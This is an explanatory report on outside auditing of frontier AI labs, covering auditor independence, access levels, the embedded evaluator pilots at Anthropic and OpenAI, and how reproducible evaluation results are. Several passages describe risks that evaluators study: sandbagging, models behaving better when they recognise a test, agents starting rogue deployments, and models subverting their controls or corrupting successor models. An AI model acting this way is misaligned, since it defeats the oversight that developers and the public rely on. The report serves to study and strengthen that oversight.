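The standard example is Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. This was only about 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue. Limiting each client to 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's revenue would not have caught the problem, because the pressure was on the partners and the local office that depended on Enron's business. After Enron and similar scandals, as Brundage recounts, the US created a nonprofit board to audit the auditors.

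Accenture's work for Anthropic raises some of the same concerns. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Even if Anthropic's first $1 billion all went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be well under 1 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. But Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A quarrel with Anthropic could therefore disrupt much more than the evaluation contract.

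Anthropic concedes that this arrangement is not ideal. According to Stanciuc, it would prefer the money to come from a pool or from government, but neither exists yet. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. The fees Anthropic pays Accenture are too small to make Accenture financially dependent. Whether Accenture is operationally dependent is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how easily its programmers could switch to another tool.

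### When the developer chooses

A developer that pays for its own audit usually also chooses the auditor. It can look for one with a lenient method or decline to rehire one that was strict.

Shopping around for an assessor can distort results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a model is so borderline that competent assessors are equally likely to pass or fail it, and that they reach their verdicts independently. A developer that hires one assessor has a 50 per cent chance of a pass. If it hires three and publishes only the best verdict, its chance rises to 87.5 per cent, because it misses a pass only if all three fail the model. The less reproducible the assessments are, the more a developer gains by shopping around. A reader who sees only the published verdict cannot tell how many others there were.

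*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping. It also calls for mandatory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. It says it is urgent to find payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of which AVERI is a founding member, has issued a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including that evaluators publish a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the standard. By his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers. He also considers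 it lenient about family and friends, and says it allows evaluators' donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot deal with the prospect of future access. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because it may hope that the developer will invite it back, and without access it has little to evaluate. Pooled funding would not remove this incentive as long as developers decided who got access.

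### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot play that role. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at an audited company would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail a similar test. Gyges also considers METR, with about 35 employees, far too small to keep track of a company with thousands.

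Gyges also criticises METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and Gyges points out that these may be worth millions of dollars. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation from which METR later split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

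Finally, Gyges notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors home.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

METR says that independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Its income comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, and it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. This rule is stricter than Transluce's. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of METR's income. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, and Gyges quotes one of these disclosures.

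METR has to run Anthropic's models to test them, so the free tokens it uses for that are hardly a gift. But it also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. That saves METR money, and a developer could stop providing them.

METR's published work offers some evidence about whether these ties make it lenient. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After seeing additional confidential material, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published this. However, this is a single case, and a finding that blocked a valuable release would be a harder test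 of METR's independence.

Gyges ranks Anthropic's power to end the arrangement as the least important objection, but it may be the hardest to answer. Even if METR cut every social and financial tie to Anthropic, Anthropic could still end its access. The same is true of Apollo Research, Transluce and Accenture, so replacing METR with another volunteer would not help. Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, and they would have similar access, but their authority would have to come from a law or a binding contract.

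In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight. By October 2026, however, a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access at Anthropic, and Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

### Why the results are hard to compare

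*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually let assessors see confidential information under individually negotiated contracts, and can influence the timing and scope of the work. As a result, each review tends to address a different question. The gpt-oss reviewers considered whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make a model dangerous, while METR considered whether Anthropic had made a good case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage anything. Even if both reviews are excellent, a customer could not use them to decide which company's model is safer.

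An assessor that applies its own tests to many companies' models avoids part of this problem. METR has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek for their ability to work autonomously, so readers can compare them on that ability. But a model's abilities account for only part of the risk it poses, and some developers gave METR much more help than others did.

Standard contracts would not be enough if the developers' claims differed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that the science lags behind the talk of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. If one developer claims that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and another claims that its safeguards are adequate, two auditors could confirm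 both claims and the reader still could not compare them.

Assessors of more ordinary AI systems have got further towards repeatable testing. BSI bases its testing service on published technical standards, including one on measuring bias, so that it can test different customers' systems in the same way. The UK government sees this as a possible model for certifying audit methods, but warns that many providers combine several methods to suit each customer, and that a certificate could imply agreement on best practice where none exists yet.

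Good records help even when an engagement is one of a kind. Anthropic revised its report on Claude Opus 4.6 while METR was assessing it, so METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the versions dated February 11 and March 3. An appendix in each review explains how METR worked and how the two reviews differ. A second assessor could at least tell which version each review covers.

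## What outside assessors may see and publish

An outside assessor sees what the developer agrees to show and is usually allowed to publish only part of it. This limits what the assessor can conclude and what anyone else can check.

### From the public interface to staff interviews

At a minimum, an assessor can send requests to the model and read its answers, as any customer can. Testers call this "black-box" access because they cannot see how the model arrives at an answer. A second team can buy the same access and repeat the test, at least until the developer changes the model. But public models have safeguards, so if one fails to write a working attack on a piece of software, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the attempt. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors also test versions without safeguards, to learn how much harm the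 model could do if the safeguards failed.

Even without safeguards, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR tested OpenAI's o3, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited information about the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites this warning to argue that some risks will not show up in tests that use only the interface. A low score in such a test doesn't rule out an ability that a high score would have shown.

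Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. An assessor who reads the raw reasoning may find remarks that the model is probably in a test. But the reasoning does not always show that a model has detected a test, as OpenAI found with Astra, so an assessor may also want access to the model's internals. These are its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the values it computes as it works. Full access to them is called "white-box" and partial access is called "grey-box".

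Assessors can learn things from company records and staff interviews that they could not learn by testing the model. Decision logs and meeting notes can show whether a safety committee saw the test results before a release. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Staff can explain in interviews whether people follow the written procedure, and may point out a problem the assessor had not thought to look for.

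Deeper access usually makes a conclusion better founded but harder to repeat. Anyone can rerun a test on a public model, but only a team the developer lets in can read its decision logs. Interviews are also hard to repeat, because a second interviewer would ask different questions and the people interviewed may have changed jobs or opinions since.

Assessors with narrow access run a different risk, that of treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and never learn of an internal tool with far broader permissions. The chatbot may also change after the audit, when someone relaxes a filter or gives it a new tool. Or its defences may be excellent, but the company may guard the model's weights so poorly that a thief could run the model without those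 defences. Two teams that examined only the chatbot could therefore reach the same conclusion about the company and both be wrong.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because developers may use a new model internally long before they release it, and a model with aims of its own could do damage during that time, for instance by corrupting its successor. Much of the risk also depends on how the company handles the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and a test of the model alone cannot measure this. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

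The break-in at Hugging Face supports the argument, because it happened during development and no test of a final version could have caught it. Apollo concludes that outside testers need the same access as employees. But Apollo was already working towards becoming an embedded assessor, so it has an interest in that conclusion. An embedded assessor might also have missed the break-in, since even OpenAI's own monitoring had gaps.

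Early access also makes the work harder to redo, because a training run happens only once. A second team has to rely on logs and on checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. An agreement for this kind of work would therefore need to specify how long the developer keeps both.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditors had. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

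| Level | Typical length and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, raw reasoning, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only sophisticated prompting and tools bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
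| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
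| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that are new to the designers of the checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through the interface found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion is honest, but it covers one system for a short time, and a longer or more skilful test might have found such evidence.

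AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests to verify that staff ran them as described, and they confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. Outsiders rarely rerun a developer's tests, so even this level would be a considerable change.

At AAL-3, someone other than the developer pays for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the United States and China might need AAL-4 audits to verify an agreement on AI safety, because each would have to assume the other might cheat.

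In January 2026, the proposal described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. It listed early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if significant investment began soon. Either of these two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

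A level describes how much the auditor had to trust the company. It doesn't cover how much readers have to trust the auditor, who could have full access for years and publish a single page.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's first large engagement of 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window from February 16 to March 16. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

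Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a joint public report. The companies saw this report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

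METR acknowledges that a company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and then quit. Companies could also have details removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

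METR's relations with the companies also influenced its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but these choices are close to the leniency that Bak-Coleman warns of in evaluators who hope to be invited back.

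### METR inside Anthropic

METR's next large engagement looked at a single company in more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, between August 12 and October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team's members put in roughly as much time as 2.5 full-time staff would have. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

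METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On its main measure, an index that combines scores on many tests, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. A second team with the same data could therefore have published a noticeably different number, but because METR gave the range, readers can see how much the result depends on the method.

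Readers can check much less of the reasoning about risk. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

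Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, a reasonable concern that a safety assessor might share. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a later assessor would at least know what to ask for. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR has enough of this evidence to give one.

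Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows that what an assessor learns can depend on which version they read. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

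The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

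### The September pledges and OpenAI's terms

While METR was at Anthropic, several heads of AI companies promised outsiders much deeper access. Dario Amodei was the first, pledging employee-like access for evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outside evaluators.

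More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them make their disagreements public. They said evaluators should control what they write, disclose their methods, their access and the terms they work under, and have no other significant business with the company. Accenture might struggle to meet the last condition at Anthropic because it is the largest user of Claude Code.

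In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them have published fairly detailed terms.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. The aim, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to find out whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, during training, in tests or in internal use. Apollo will also assess whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

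Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Starting in early December, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also mentions a plan for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

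METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Within that run, it can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

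The table compares the engagements with the most detailed public terms.

| | METR, four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and staff | One-month window | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Four months, six staff | Six weeks; OpenAI must approve the staff |
| Access | Top internal models, raw reasoning, answers about AI use and monitoring | Internal data, private Risk Report, about 15 interviews | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, researchers | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, safety cases |
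| Pay | No fee | No fee, but free tokens | Apollo generally charges market rates | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Companies could redact or anonymise; METR noted only what it judged highly relevant | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had | OpenAI can request it for confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information; Transluce can disclose the effect on its conclusions |
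| Right to publish | Joint report without company approval | Main conclusions about risk | Two reports, with limits on what employees said | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Exit and disputes | Companies could leave silently | Anthropic can end the access | Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |

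Critics soon objected that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show what staff discuss among themselves. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks assessors need such conversations to find their blind spots.

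OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them. OpenAI said they fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

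Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, which is strong evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept that pledge. OpenAI may still keep it, and the 2027 assessment will be an early sign. OpenAI's point about standards is right in the narrow sense that there was no agreed standard for embedded work. But the AI Evaluator Forum had published the more general AEF-1 on December 4, 2025, and its letter on embedding two months before OpenAI's announcement.

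### Terms that stop a second team

Transluce may learn something important from an internal-only model, but OpenAI lets it publish results only about released models. A second team would find this restriction especially hard to work around. Outsiders will be able to rerun some of the published tests, but only on released models, which they already knew the most about. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is part of OpenAI's own governance.

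Rules on publishing what employees say have a more mixed effect. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A company could withhold confirmation to keep an awkward remark from being published, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But the rule also gives Apollo a reason to look for evidence beyond one person's recollection, and a second assessor is more likely to be able to check that evidence.

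Discretion over access is also a problem. Transluce can request more material as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it, so a second team might make the same request and get a different answer. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which would at least let the second team make the same requests.

An assessor's verdict can also depend on access to evidence outside the report it is reviewing, as METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report illustrates. The report had flaws, including a missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR (2026) would probably have rejected the report's claim of very low risk from automated research if it had relied on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*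 explains that METR also drew on confidential material from other work with Anthropic. A second reviewer who had only the report could have reached the opposite verdict without making a mistake.

Companies could allow a second check without publishing their secrets by showing the same confidential file to another team under the same restrictions. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the "clean teams" used in company mergers, which examine a rival's confidential records but take no part in decisions that could exploit them. It also recommends test environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the assessor's tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the tests, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

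AEF-1, which is both a standard and a checklist, would mainly help assessors record the conditions of an engagement. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other assessors did the same, readers could see whether one of two disagreeing assessors had been shown more than the other, and a second team could ask for matching conditions. Transluce is not a neutral party, since its *Governance* states that it founded and chairs the forum behind the standard.

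The standard's rules on independence also have gaps. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose if a competitor of the company owns part of the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. A regulator could also make a developer admit a second team, which a checklist cannot do. The Future of Life Institute describes European Union provisions under which the European Commission could obtain every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. The Commission could then examine the evidence behind a voluntary assessment without relying on the developer's goodwill.

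## Why the same test gives different results

Two teams with equal access to a model can still report different scores for it. Some of the difference is due to chance, and the rest comes from how the teams ran the test, such as which tasks they picked or which grader they used.

### How much chance can explain

When a team tests a model on n tasks picked at random from a large pool, and the model passes a share p of them, the standard error estimates how far that share typically falls from the one the whole pool would give:

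standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose two teams each pick their own 200 tasks from the same pool. One finds that the model passes 60 per cent, and the other finds 72 per cent. The standard errors are about 3.5 and 3.2 percentage points. Because the teams picked independently, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.2²), or about 4.7 points. The 12-point gap is more than two and a half times that. If both teams were measuring the same thing, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1 per cent of the time, so they should compare their methods.

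ISO's approach to measurement splits the scatter among teams into two variances, which are squared standard deviations:

reproducibility variance = within-team variance + between-team variance

The within-team part is the variation a team would see if it repeated its own test. The between-team part comes from what the teams do differently. In the example, the two results have a variance of 72 (half the square of their 12-point difference), and the within-team variance is about 11. That leaves a between-team variance of about 61, or a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. Two teams are far too few to estimate this figure reliably, but it shows why a bigger test would not settle the dispute. Doubling the number of tasks would halve the within-team variance but leave the between-team variance unchanged.

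The within-team part has two sources of its own, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data variance and prediction variance. Some tasks are harder than others, so the score depends on which ones the team picked. The model may also handle the same task differently each time. If the team runs each task K times and averages the results:

within-team variance = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

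METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of passing each inconsistent task, prediction variance would make up a third of the total variance. On 200 such tasks, running each one ten times instead of once would cut the standard error from about 3.5 percentage points to 3.0. A thousand runs per task would only cut it to 2.9, so reducing it further would require more tasks.

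These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but test suites often contain groups of similar tasks. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in 80 families, so METR resamples whole families when it calculates its margins of error. If two teams use the same tasks, they can compare results task by task. Differences in difficulty then largely cancel out, so a smaller gap between the teams' scores can be meaningful.

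### Two institutes, one test

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the international network of government AI safety institutes has published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States helped run the pilot but did not take part in the third exercise. The second exercise was meant to build a shared way of testing models across many languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

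*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which aimed mainly to improve test methods rather than to rate models. In one half, Singapore ran tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and institutes from other countries translated the tasks and graded the results. In the other, Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models hacking puzzles and varied the settings. The exercise revealed a good deal about the effect of settings but little about how results vary between teams, because the institutes shared out the work instead of each doing all of it.

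Singapore and South Korea later came much closer to a true test of reproducibility. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and customer service scenarios in which an agent could mishandle private data. Each country's institute built its own testing pipeline, but both used the same three models, AI grader and criteria. They ran each scenario ten times per model. The table shows the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe.

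| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Written by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs agree to within five points. In the sixth, Model B succeeded in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. The institutes disagreed about how often it did the job correctly but hardly about whether it was safe, since it met every safety criterion in 60 runs in Singapore and 59 in Korea.

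If the runs were independent, the standard error of this 23-point difference would be about 9 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the 60 runs cover only six scenarios, too few to say much about other scenarios. This gap is also the largest of six, which makes it more likely to be due to chance. The result is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the pipelines affected Model B's score on these tasks.

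The pipelines differed in how they simulated the user. In Singapore's, another AI model played the user and talked to the agent directly, while in Korea's the agent called the simulated user as a tool. Singapore also relied more on imitation software and Korea on live services. They set different limits on the length of a run, and Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's scenarios that hit its limit. The simulated user's mistakes added more variation. In about 5 per cent of Singapore's runs it began acting as the assistant, and in one Korean scenario it made up a flight confirmation that the agent then relied on. The comparison cannot show which difference mattered most, but other studies have varied one thing at a time.

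### Random output

Larsen's small chatbots did not always answer a request the same way twice. Agents take many steps, so an early difference between two runs can change the steps that follow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the least random setting. The paper estimates that a tester would need about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point one.

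Results on a single task can vary even more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six pairings of an agent with a model, 52 times each. The standard deviation across identical runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. Ranking them reliably would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each.

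Long question-and-answer tests can be far steadier. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports running each model three times on every benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.2 points or less on the larger benchmarks but reached 4.2 points on the least stable benchmark.

Temperature affects some models more than others. In the joint exercise, one model's average score on a set of hacking puzzles called Intercode fell by 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other model was much less sensitive. Korea found no significant effect when it varied the temperature in the tests of fraud and leaks. A written procedure that omits the temperature might therefore be reproducible for one model but not for another.

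### The choice of tasks

METR's time horizons show how much depends on the tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would take. It describes how hard the work is, not how long the model runs. METR pays experts to do software tasks against the clock, or estimates how long they would need. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

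chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR (2026) reviewed its method in March and found that the choice of tasks is probably the largest source of uncertainty in these estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite, but about 7 hours without the 15 per cent of tasks that are public. METR suspects that a handful of tasks suited the model. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic said the model had not trained on them.

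Changing the test suite can also alter the apparent pace of progress. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, partly because of random variation. Since 2023, time horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the mix of difficulty probably changed slightly because it had no rigid rules for selecting the new tasks.

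The analysis also adds uncertainty. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. Better results can also lower a model's score. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper.

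Evaluators are also running out of tasks that are hard enough for strong models. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. A second team would have to decide for itself how to weigh those scores. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

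### Elicitation and tools

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that decides what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. A better harness can reveal abilities that the model doesn't show with a worse one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an experiment by Lewis (2026) in which changing how the harness managed the model's limited working text raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a neutral harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

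Other changes made little difference. In the joint exercise, the institutes found that removing one of the agents' tools for running commands or Python code had no significant effect overall, nor did rewriting the prompts. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. When the agents lost one tool, they often did the same job with another. Lewis's models had no similar way to make up for a shortage of working text, which may explain why a better harness helped them so much. The institutes caution that more capable models might respond differently.

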